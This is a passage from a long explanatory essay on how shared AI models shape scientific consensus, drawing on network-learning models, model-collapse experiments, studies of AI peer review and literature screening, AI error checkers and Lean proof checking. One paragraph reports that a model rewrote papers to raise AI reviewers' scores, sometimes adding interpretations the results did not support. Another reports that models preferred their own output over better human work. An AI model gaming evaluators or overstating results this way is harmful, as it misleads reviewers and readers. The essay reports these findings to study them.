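If everyone relies on the AI equally and it represents the two groups in proportion to their size, it reduces the gap whether updating is fast or slow. In the second row, the AI brings the cardiologists' views to the kidney specialists, who rely on it heavily, but the cardiologists rely on it very little. With fast updating, the result is worse than having no AI.

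#### How fast should the AI update?

An AI that updates slowly preserves more of what people believed before the cardiologists reinforced one another's views, while one that updates quickly keeps absorbing beliefs that the network and its own earlier summaries have already distorted.

Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem concerns whether a developer can choose training weights that are sure to help without knowing exactly how divided the groups are or who relies on the AI. Some choices improve learning in every case they consider if inertia is above a certain threshold, but essentially none do below it. Their proof, which assumes that the possible networks include some very divided ones, puts this threshold at one half or higher.

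This test is demanding because the AI has to help even if one group ignores it almost completely and the other listens to almost nothing else. An AI that fails the test may still help in most situations, as the fast one does in the first row of the table. If the developer knows the network and each group's reliance on the AI, there is always a range of weights that doesn't make learning worse.

Slow updating alone is not a safeguard, because it gives poorly chosen training weights more influence over the final consensus. In the last two rows, this makes the gap larger than it is under fast updating.

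#### Whose beliefs should it learn from?

Acemoglu and colleagues consider two groups that rely on the AI equally, one twice the size of the other. They prove that putting more than 80% of the training weight on the larger group always makes learning worse, and that the gap grows as the groups become more divided. The weight could easily pass 80% if the larger group also publishes more.

Giving the minority extra weight can overcorrect. When the minority has more than half of the training weight and people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight helps if the groups are moderately divided. It does harm if they are well connected, because there is little to correct, or if they are very divided, because people in one group hear too little from the other to offset the AI's bias.

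#### One global system or several local ones?

In the last part of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues model two topics and two groups, each with direct evidence about only one topic. A local AI for each topic learns only from the group that has the evidence, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. They prove that these local systems improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI, and that replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

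Suppose the cardiologists have evidence about the heart and the kidney specialists about the kidneys. Without AI, the informed group has 75% of the influence on the heart question but only 25% on the kidney question. With fast local systems, to which the informed group gives 40% weight and the other group 10%, these figures rise to 87% and 53%. With the fast global system from the first row of the table, the figures are 72% and 28%.

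The global system does badly partly because, in the model, it must use the same training weights for every topic. A real language model might give more weight to kidney specialists' writing when someone asks about kidneys. If it did so reliably, this argument against a single system would be much weaker.

The AI in this model also accurately reports a weighted average of people's beliefs, which start out unbiased. All the harm comes from giving some people too much influence and others too little. An AI that left out the kidney disease would add an error of its own, and nobody in the model could correct it by going back to the trial report.

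### Why too few readers stay independent

Acemoglu and colleagues fix how much each person relies on the AI. In reality people choose how much to rely on it, and the hiring example shows why their choices might be bad for the group. When both firms use the algorithm, a firm that goes back to its own evaluator loses about 0.6 while its competitor gains about 2.5, so neither firm has an incentive to switch, even though the two would be better off in total if one did.

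Readers have the same problem. If two readers both follow the model, each has a 60% chance of finding the flaw, and the chance that at least one of them finds it is also 60%. If one of them works independently, that reader's chance falls to 57%, but the chance that at least one of them finds it rises to 83%. The independent reader also has to spend an afternoon with the full report, while the other reads a summary in two minutes, so each would prefer the other to do the extra work.

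Economists call a benefit to others an externality, and they expect people to provide too little of anything whose benefits go mostly to others. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) applies this to learning. Someone who works through a problem gets an answer and also adds to what the community knows, but does all the work for only part of the benefit. People therefore make too little effort even without AI, which fits the evidence that most scientists copied references long before chatbots existed. An AI that supplies the answer removes much of the remaining reason to do the work. As fewer people contribute, the knowledge that the AI draws on also gets worse.

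The size of the harm depends on how readily people give up the effort. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* stresses that knowledge collapses in the model only if people cut back sharply once the AI meets their immediate needs. Curiosity, professional norms and institutional obligations could keep them working. A scientist who finds a serious flaw may earn a publication and a reputation, which makes independent reading more rewarding than the example suggests. But most careful reading turns up no flaw, and the scientist then usually has nothing to publish.

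## Does a research community lose by settling on one approach too soon?

Rewards such as publications and prizes can encourage careful reading and also keep researchers from all taking the same approach. The best-known argument for this comes from Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), a paper in the philosophy of science. Kitcher imagines a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody builds models, and the group will never find the structure if only model-building can reveal it.

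To compare ways of dividing the work, Kitcher needs to know how much each extra person helps. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is:

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labour, and k sets how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 50% for X-rays and 30% for model-building, and k is 0.1, so that 23 people bring either method to about 90% of its p. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up. The community has a 50% chance of finding the structure if everyone uses X-rays, and a 79% chance if 53 people use X-rays and 47 build models.

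Chemists who care only about winning a prize would come close to this split. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, a crowded method becomes less attractive. With these numbers, nobody gains by switching once 63 people use X-rays and 37 build models. That split also gives the community about a 79% chance of success.

Kitcher's chemists all agree about which method is better, but they can still choose different ones. A language model that gave every chemist the same ranking of the methods would therefore do no harm here, provided the chemists could judge each method's prospects and see how many people were working on it. But if a method needs many people before it makes any progress, a single chemist who switches to it gains nothing, and a large community can get stuck. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors could solve this problem by moving whole teams. The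 argument may also be fragile. On their project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that slightly weakening two of Kitcher's key assumptions leads to qualitatively different behaviour.

### How bad luck can end a search

Researchers usually have to try a method to learn how promising it is, so they stop learning about it once nobody uses it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman published an influential model of this problem in 2007. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor explain the model in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) with the example of doctors choosing between two drugs.

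Suppose the doctors know that an old drug works for 50% of patients. A new drug works for either 50.1% or 49.9%, and they don't know which. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better, and prescribes it if that number is above 0.5. In each round, every doctor treats 1,000 patients. The doctors then use their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to to revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

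Suppose the new drug is better, but a doctor whose belief in it is 0.52 sees it work for only 485 of 1,000 patients. A result at least that bad happens about one time in six. This result lowers the doctor's belief to 0.49, so the doctor goes back to the old drug. If bad luck pushes every doctor's belief below 0.5, nobody prescribes the new drug, no further evidence about it arrives, and the community stays with the worse treatment.

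Zollman found that this happened more often when all the doctors saw one another's results, because a run of bad luck could discourage everyone at once. When the doctors formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results, some missed the bad news and kept prescribing the new drug. Their results could eventually persuade the others to return to it. The ring took longer to agree but was more likely to settle on the better drug. It benefited from transient diversity, which means that a community's approaches vary while a question is open and then converge.

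If every doctor learned about every new result through a language model, the ring would become a fully connected community. By Zollman's argument, this change could make the doctors less reliable even if the model made no mistakes about any study.

If the model did misread studies, an overbroad negative claim about the new drug would be harder to correct than an overbroad positive one. Doctors who read an exaggerated account of the drug's success would prescribe it and gradually correct their view from their patients' results. But if the model turned "did not work in these patients" into "does not work", doctors would stop prescribing the drug and might never find out whether it works in other patients.

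### The case of stomach ulcers

Zollman uses the history of peptic ulcers to illustrate the danger of settling too soon. In the usual account, some researchers attributed ulcers to excess acid and others to bacteria. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria responsible. Researchers then neglected the bacterial theory for about three decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the major cause of the disease. Zollman argued that researchers might have accepted the bacterial theory sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study or found it convincing.

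The historical evidence for this account is weak. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the eleven years before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed them in detail, whereas 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. Researchers therefore seem to have largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer's study. They had reasons to do so, since earlier claims to have identified the responsible bacterium had failed to replicate, and an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion appeared to work well.

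The search covered a single database, so it could have missed work on bacteria published elsewhere. But Radomski and colleagues also doubt that the usual story is plausible. An earlier paper, which Palmer cited, had already warned that the stain was unsuitable. If Palmer's study had been so widely read, more people could have noticed the problem, unless they had all relied on a summary that left out the stain. Radomski and colleagues add that it is hard to find another historical case in which communication alone led scientists to abandon a better theory.

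### How often does less communication help?

Zollman originally suggested that sparse communication makes communities more reliable however much the two methods differ. Rosenstock and colleagues tested the model over a wider range of settings, running it at least 10,000 times for each, and found that this holds only when the problem is hard. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked for 51% of patients, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

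If the new drug works for 50.1% of patients, it will look worse than the old one in about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients. If it works for 52.5%, it will look worse in only about 5% of batches, and almost never when several doctors pool their results.

Larger communities also had less to gain from the ring. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 50.1% for the better drug, the ring found that drug in every run and the fully connected community found it in 99.12% of them. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20. Few medical communities would wait almost a hundred times as long to avoid an error that happens less than 1% of the time, particularly when the better drug helps only one more patient in a thousand.

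The benefit of sparse communication grew when doctors treated fewer patients per round, because small samples mislead more often. Fields that rely on small studies may therefore be more vulnerable than the results for 1,000 patients imply. Even so, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than hiding good data from people. Researchers could demand more evidence before abandoning a method, or some could keep testing the method that looks worse.

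A related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers sometimes try the method they consider inferior, supports the second remedy. Rosenstock and colleagues report that the ring did better than the fully connected community when researchers did this 5% of the time, but worse when they did it 35% of the time. These differences also shrank on easier problems. The result suggests that a source everyone shares is less dangerous if its users keep investigating for themselves.

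Zollman (2025) accepts in a later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, that diversity has little value on easy problems. The survey also cites several experiments in which groups searching for good solutions to a difficult problem sometimes did better when members saw less of one another's work. But measures that preserve diversity also delay agreement, and some can split a community into camps. Wu and O'Connor (2022) likewise warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that a community can suffer if it takes too long to agree on a successful theory.

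### Searching a landscape with AI advice

A choice between two drugs leaves out most of what researchers have to decide. They make many decisions about each study, and the best choice for one can depend on the others. Some modellers therefore picture research as a landscape, in which each place is a combination of decisions and its height represents how well the combination works.

Suppose a team must choose between a low and a high dose, and between a short and a long trial. The four combinations have these scores:

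| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 6 | 4 |
| High dose | 3 | 10 |

A team that starts with a low dose and a short trial gets worse results if it changes either decision alone. It is on a local peak, which is higher than every point one step away but lower than the highest point in the landscape. To reach the high dose and long trial, it must change both decisions at once or copy a team that is already there. If decisions don't affect one another, the landscape has a single peak and any team that keeps improving will reach it. The more the decisions interact, the more local peaks there are.

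Fazelpour and colleagues simulated communities of 100 researchers on landscapes with 20 yes-or-no decisions, which allow more than a million combinations. In the runs they present in most detail, the value of each decision depended on nine others. An AI could advise on ten of the decisions, such as how to analyse the data, but not on the other ten, which might include how to involve patients. Each researcher started with a random combination and had the expertise to explore only 5, 10 or 15 of the decisions alone, depending on the community.

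In each round, a researcher did one of three things:

- With a probability of 10%, the researcher looked at the colleagues they were connected to and copied all 20 decisions of the most successful one.
- Otherwise, the researcher might ask the AI. How often this happened varied between communities, from 12.5% to 87.5% of the remaining rounds.
- If they did neither, the researcher tried changing one decision within their own expertise.

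Researchers adopted a change only if it improved their score, but the attempt used up the round either way. The simplest AI advised everyone to copy the ten relevant decisions of whoever currently had the highest score in the whole community. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities that had no AI.

This uniform advice reduced diversity by an average of 25%. Diversity here means the number of decisions on which two researchers differed, averaged over all pairs and added up over the whole run. A community could therefore lose diversity by becoming more alike or by reaching agreement sooner.

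The effect on final scores depended mainly on how separable the AI's ten decisions were from the other ten. Fazelpour and colleagues measure this by modularity, the share of all dependencies that stay within one of the two sets of decisions. At a modularity of 1, the two sets are separate problems. At 0.8 or above, uniform advice reliably improved the average final score, particularly when researchers used it at low to moderate rates. At 0.7 or below, the advice made little difference at best and did harm when researchers used it heavily.

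The effect of AI advice also depended on researchers' own expertise. In the first tenth of the rounds, the advice seemed to help whether researchers could explore five decisions by themselves or fifteen. When they could explore only five, it led the community to try things it would otherwise have missed, and a small benefit lasted to the end. Communities whose researchers could explore fifteen often finished with lower scores than similar communities without AI.

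### Why the same advice can hold a community back

Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways uniform advice does harm. The first is premature convergence. The researcher with the highest score early on may be near a local peak. If everyone copies that researcher's decisions, the whole community climbs the same peak, and soon nobody is left elsewhere to find a higher one. Zollman's doctors converge too early in a similar way when they all abandon the new drug, but they are misled by early failure rather than early success.

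The other problem is advice that does not fit the user's circumstances. In the trial example, suppose the most successful team uses a high dose and a long trial, and the AI can advise only on the dose. It recommends the high dose to everyone. A team with a short trial rejects the advice because its score would fall from 6 to 3, but it has lost a round in which it could have explored for itself. Over many rounds, the community tries fewer ideas and its members have less to learn from one another.

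On highly separable problems, uniform advice substantially reduced diversity but improved the final score, because researchers were agreeing on better methods. So a fall in diversity alone doesn't show that a community is doing worse.

### Randomized and personalized advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two alternative AIs to see whether either could avoid these problems. A randomized AI picked someone at random from the top tenth of the community and recommended that person's ten decisions. A personalized AI looked at all 20 of the user's decisions and recommended whichever single change to the AI's ten would improve the user's score most.

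| Advice | Separate problems (modularity of 1) | Closely linked problems |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Helped, but less with heavy use | Little or no benefit, and harmful with heavy use |
| Randomized | Helped even with heavy use | Little or no benefit, and harmful with heavy use |
| Personalized | Helped slightly less than randomized advice | Helped substantially |

Randomized advice keeps researchers from all copying one person, but the advice is no more likely to suit each recipient. A team with a short trial gains nothing from a choice of several doses that work only in long trials. Making a language model's answers more varied may therefore do little for researchers whose problems the model doesn't understand.

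Personalized advice is designed to suit its user. It also leads people to different choices, so at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased diversity. In a further test, the AI again recommended all ten decisions of an existing researcher, but chose the researcher whose decisions would work best for the user. This did much better than uniform advice, which suggests that fitting the user's circumstances accounts for much of the benefit.

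On fully separate problems, personalized advice always recommended the best next step, which can lead straight to the nearest local peak. An AI that could recommend two changes at once did better. Communities also did better when members focused their own exploration on decisions the AI could not advise on. With every kind of AI, performance rose and then fell as use increased.

The personalized AI is highly idealized because it has access to every decision the user has made and the true effect of every change it evaluates. Real researchers may not be able to describe everything that matters about their work, and a real model can only estimate a change's effect. A version that sometimes recommended a random change performed only slightly worse, but it still had complete information about the user. Fazelpour and colleagues also warn that real personalized systems could reinforce people's existing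 beliefs. The simulation can't capture this because the simulated researchers have no beliefs that could be false.

For the same reason, these results apply more directly to lost variety than to shared misreadings. The simulated researchers immediately see the true value of any advice, so bad advice wastes one round and never misleads them. The AI also never misreports evidence. By contrast, a doctor who reads that the blood-pressure drug works in people with hypertension may prescribe it for years to patients it doesn't help. The simulation shows that a shared adviser can hold back a community even when nobody in it believes anything false. Fazelpour and colleagues expect unsuitable advice to do far more harm in real research. However, simulated communities stop searching once everyone agrees, while real scientists may reopen a question when someone develops a new instrument or notices an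 anomaly.

### When models learn from one another

Variety can also disappear from the models. As people publish more AI-written text, developers will train their models on more of it. A model that learns only from its own output gradually gets worse, a process called model collapse. Information that the model rarely reproduces drops out of the text, so the next version can't learn it. Some researchers fear that this will lead to knowledge collapse, in which the ideas available to people become narrower and less accurate.

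Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several distinct models would slow this decline. They started with 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model, divided the same 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia text among the copies, and trained each on its own share. Each model then wrote continuations of passages from its share. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the models, and trained them on it. They repeated this process for ten rounds of training in total.

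After each round, they measured the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text that they had set aside. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. They averaged it over all the models in a group and then over the rounds so far.

A single model did best over the first three rounds with a model called OPT and the first two with GPT-2, but over all ten rounds groups of four did best with both. Groups of sixteen began badly because each model had trained on only a sixteenth of the original text, but they improved as the models trained on one another's output. When Hodel and West used versions of OPT and GPT-2 almost three times as large, single models deteriorated more sharply and groups of sixteen did best over ten rounds.

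The members of these groups had learned different things, but each also trained on less AI-written text per round than a single model did, which may have limited the damage. After further tests, Hodel and West concluded that the amount of data alone could not explain the results. They also found that adding more models trained on the same text did not prevent collapse, whereas pairing OPT with GPT-2 worked better than pairing two copies of either. A market with many similar models may therefore offer little protection.

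It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial models, which are probably thousands of times larger. Developers can also filter their training data and keep using text written by people. When Hodel and West replaced 10% of the AI-written text with genuine text in each round, the decline slowed, most of all for the single model, so the advantage of several models shrank but did not disappear.

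Perplexity is also a poor measure of misreadings, because a model could predict Wikipedia articles well and still turn "these patients" into "patients". But the experiment suggests how a detail could be lost to later models. If those models learned about the blood-pressure trial mostly from AI-written reviews that left out the kidney disease, rather than from the trial report, even a model that summarized its sources faithfully would pass on the error.

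## Do shared models weaken or strengthen the checks that catch errors?

The author, the journal's referee and a later reader can each correct an AI-written review before it misleads later models. But if all three rely on the same model, and it overlooks the kidney disease in the blood-pressure trial every time, their three checks are no more likely to catch the error than one.

Suppose each check misses 20% of errors. If three checks are independent, 8 errors in 1,000 get past all of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the three checks are identical, 200 in 1,000 get through, the same as with a single check.

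Even partly shared blind spots can let many errors through. If the model always misses 100 of the 1,000 errors, and each check also misses a different random 100 of the other 900, each check still misses 20%, but about 101 errors get past all three. A fourth check by the same model would catch almost none of them. A hurried referee who opens the trial report and catches only 30% of errors would catch about 30 of them, provided the errors the model always misses are no harder for people to catch.

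This calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a model misses the same things when it writes, referees and answers questions. A model that drops the kidney disease from a summary might still notice the omission if someone gives it the trial report and asks whether the summary is too broad.

### How alike are AI peer reviews?

Machine-learning conferences offer the best evidence, because some of them publish their reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, a leading conference. Detection software classified 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated. Papers had about four reviews each, so if the AI-generated reviews were distributed randomly, roughly one paper in five would have had at least two.

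To measure how alike the reviews were, Baumann and colleagues turned each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and wording. They then compared pairs of embeddings, a and b, by cosine similarity:

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for how large the numbers in each list are. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers also had AI reviewers built on GPT-5.1 and Claude write new reviews of 60 of the papers.

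| Average similarity | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Different papers, real reviews | 0.467 (includes AI-assisted) | 0.486 |
| Different papers, simulated AI reviewers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |
| Same paper, simulated AI reviewers | 0.811 | 0.882 |

The difference between the real reviews is small, and because it comes from reviews of different papers, it mostly shows that AI reviews are more generic. In the simulation, GPT's most common stock phrase appeared in its reviews of 13.3% of papers and Claude's in 21.7%, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

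The comparison of reviews of the same paper is more relevant to the worry about shared blind spots, and the gap in that comparison widened when Baumann and colleagues looked only at the weaknesses and questions the reviews raised. But cosine similarity can't distinguish shared errors from shared accuracy or style. Two reviews will have similar embeddings if they point out the same real flaw, but also if they phrase different complaints in the same way.

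The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores, so they seem to reflect a shared standard of quality that people don't use. Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better. Among papers with both kinds of review, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. This is weak evidence that the human scores were more accurate, because the decision-makers see those scores before deciding. The human averages probably also combined more reviews per paper, which would make them less noisy.

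Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors are spread across reviewers and partly cancel, whereas AI errors are centralized. But with only about four reviewers per paper, much of the human error remains. They cite experiments at another conference, NeurIPS, in which about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by different reviewers. In the earlier example of readers estimating a drug's effect, using the same model made the average more accurate for groups of up to eleven readers, despite the model's bias. AI reviews might similarly make the decision on a single paper more reliable while biasing thousands of decisions in the same direction.

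Authors can exploit a bias that AI reviewers share. Baumann and colleagues gave a model each of the 60 papers with an AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper without new experiments. The rewrites raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and cost about 25 cents per paper. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the results did not support. Scores rose with both GPT and Claude reviewers, whereas a trick that works on one human referee may not work on another.

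### Differences between the models

A comparison of three companies' models found less uniformity. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference had accepted a third of the papers as talks ("orals") and a third as posters, and had rejected the rest. Gemini was the most lenient, with a median rating of 8 for accepted papers and 6 for rejected ones. GPT, Claude and the human reviewers all had medians of 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones.

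Being more lenient doesn't make a reviewer independent, however. If Gemini added two points to each of GPT's ratings, both would rank the papers in the same order and could miss all the same flaws. The study compares the distributions of the models' ratings but doesn't test whether the models were wrong about the same papers. All three models failed to rate orals above posters. The human reviewers did rate orals higher, but their ratings had probably influenced which papers were chosen for talks.

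Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also sorted the weaknesses mentioned in AI and human reviews into 14 themes. The two groups shared several major themes, but AI reviews more often mentioned missing comparisons with existing methods, and human reviews more often mentioned computing costs. The themes are broad, so two reviews that share one may describe different flaws. AI may also have written some of the "human" reviews, since Baumann and colleagues found many AI-written reviews at the same conference.

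*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared individual criticisms of 50 ICLR papers and 31 *Nature Communications* papers. GPT-5's reviews of the ICLR papers covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. GPT-5 had an advantage because its reviews contained a median of 36 separate points, compared with 11 in human reviews. When the number of points was held equal, GPT-5 did about as well as a human reviewer.

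People who referee the same paper therefore notice largely different things, and adding a model to the panel can be useful. GPT-5 covered 46% of the concerns classed as essential, so a journal using it alone would have missed more than half. Fichtl and colleagues did not test whether several models would miss the same concerns. They also used language models to compare the reviews, and in benchmark tests such judges have favoured models that make mistakes like their own.

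AAAI, another AI conference, added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of every main submission in 2026. Baumann and colleagues report that participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. Participants also found that the AI reviews gave more weight to minor issues and made more technical errors than the human reviews did.

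### When two models replace two human screeners

In a systematic review, reviewers first screen titles and abstracts for studies that might be eligible. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* recommends that at least two people do this without seeing each other's decisions. A person working alone misses about 13% of eligible studies, according to *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, a plan for such a review. If two people's misses were independent and they kept every study that either one chose, they would miss only about 1.7%.

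Some teams now give both roles to models. For *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, models from DeepSeek and Mistral screened the records without access to each other's answers, and people settled the disagreements. This saves work where the models agree, but they also agree when they make the same mistake. The review warns that two models are not independent evidence of correctness. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) likewise calls high agreement between models ambiguous, because their errors are probably correlated.

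A second model catches fewer missed studies when both models tend to miss the same ones. In a review of *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, LLaMA 3.3 found 67.5% of the eligible studies in a human-labelled sample, and LLaMA 4 Scout found 80%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 6.5% of eligible studies (0.325 × 0.2). If LLaMA 4 Scout missed only studies that LLaMA 3.3 also missed, both would miss 20%, and LLaMA 3.3 would find no additional studies. A person who checked only the models' disagreements would not see the studies both missed. The team also had people check uncertain and low-confidence cases, and concluded that neither model should exclude studies by itself.

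Models can do much better. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, some combinations of models and prompts found every eligible study, and one of them reduced screening work by 41.81%. These were the best combinations, and performance varied between reviews, so a team can't assume the same combination will work on its own topic.

Testing a model on a sample before relying on it helps only if the test is demanding. The team planning the review of deaths in humanitarian crises will let a model screen alone once it agrees with two human reviewers on at least 98% of a batch of 300 abstracts. If only six of the 300 were eligible, a model that rejected everything would pass. The share of eligible studies the model finds would be a better test than overall agreement.

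A model can also work alongside a human screener. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes two ways to combine their decisions. If the review keeps every study that either the person or the model selects, it misses fewer eligible studies but lets in more irrelevant ones. Requiring both to select a study has the opposite effect. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), models flagged studies that people had handled wrongly and the review might otherwise have lost.

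### Can models find errors that people missed?

Published papers contain many errors that models can find. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and a leading machine-learning journal. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated tables and claims that contradict the reported results. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

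The researchers examined 316 of these flags and confirmed that 263 were real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. They considered about a third of the confirmed mistakes potentially serious enough to affect the results or mislead readers. To measure recall, the share of mistakes the checker finds, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them. It did somewhat worse in the text (56%) than in the mathematics (67%), which matters because most overgeneralizations are in the text. But these percentages come from small samples, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

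One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million, and the checker flagged the error. It had no search tool, so the right figure must have come from its training. A model with such broad knowledge can catch mistakes that a tired referee would miss. But if most web pages had repeated the wrong figure, the model might have missed the error, or even flagged a paper that gave the right figure.

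A checker with 60% recall is very useful if its misses are unrelated to those of human referees, because it would catch more than half of the mistakes they miss. It is less useful if the same model wrote the paper, since the 40% it misses may include many of its own mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues' test doesn't settle this, because the researchers chose which mistakes to plant. Their checker did use GPT-5 both to find mistakes and to discard false alarms. The second pass can improve precision, but it can't recover mistakes the first pass missed.

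Tests in which models plant the errors have a similar gap. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models insert errors that undermine a paper's main claims, producing 713 examples for testing other models. This is an easy way to make a large test, but a model is unlikely to plant an error it can't recognize, so the test may leave out the errors that models all tend to miss.

AI checkers can also raise false alarms. Thelwall had three smaller models check articles in eight journals for "clear errors". One flagged almost every article, and another flagged over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. These flags weren't necessarily wrong, since Bianchi and colleagues' checker also flagged almost every paper and most of its flags were real errors. But when nearly every article is flagged, an editor can't use the flags to decide which ones need a correction.

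A model may also be a poor judge of its own work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. If the same happens when models check accounts of research, a referee's model might approve the overbroad sentence about the drug and suggest rewriting a careful one that mentions the kidney disease.

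### Why a proof checker is different

Mathematicians have a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Lean's kernel, which does the checking, applies fixed rules of logic. It has no training data, so it can't share misconceptions that a model got from web pages. It will reject an invalid step even if a hundred copies of a model make it.

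The biggest proof checked in this way is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

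The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses. A hypothesis is a condition under which a theorem holds, so dropping one is like leaving the kidney disease out of the drug trial. Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more notable. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. The theorem is true but its published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

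The agents probably shared many blind spots, but this did little harm because the kernel checked every step. Sharing a model is much less dangerous when something unlike the model does the final check.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct: for natural numbers a, b and c, and n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, and somebody would notice the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to spot, because Lean will accept its proof.

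Readers can also assume that Lean checked more than it did. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily think so. For the classification of finite simple groups, the meaning of the final theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom managed to prove it.

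The argument people read may also differ from the one Lean checked. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. The formal proof establishes the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof still has to check it. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) found that some intermediate results in Anthropic's formal proof were narrower than those in the papers it drew on, though none of the differences revealed a mathematical error.

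Most research has no such checker. Lean could confirm that a conclusion follows from a list of facts about the drug trial, but it couldn't detect that the list left out the kidney disease.

### Can one update correct everyone?

A proof checker that everyone uses can be a shared source of error. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug that let the proof checker Lean accept an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the company's article, reports that the bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. A single patch fixed it, and anyone can now recheck an old proof with the corrected version.

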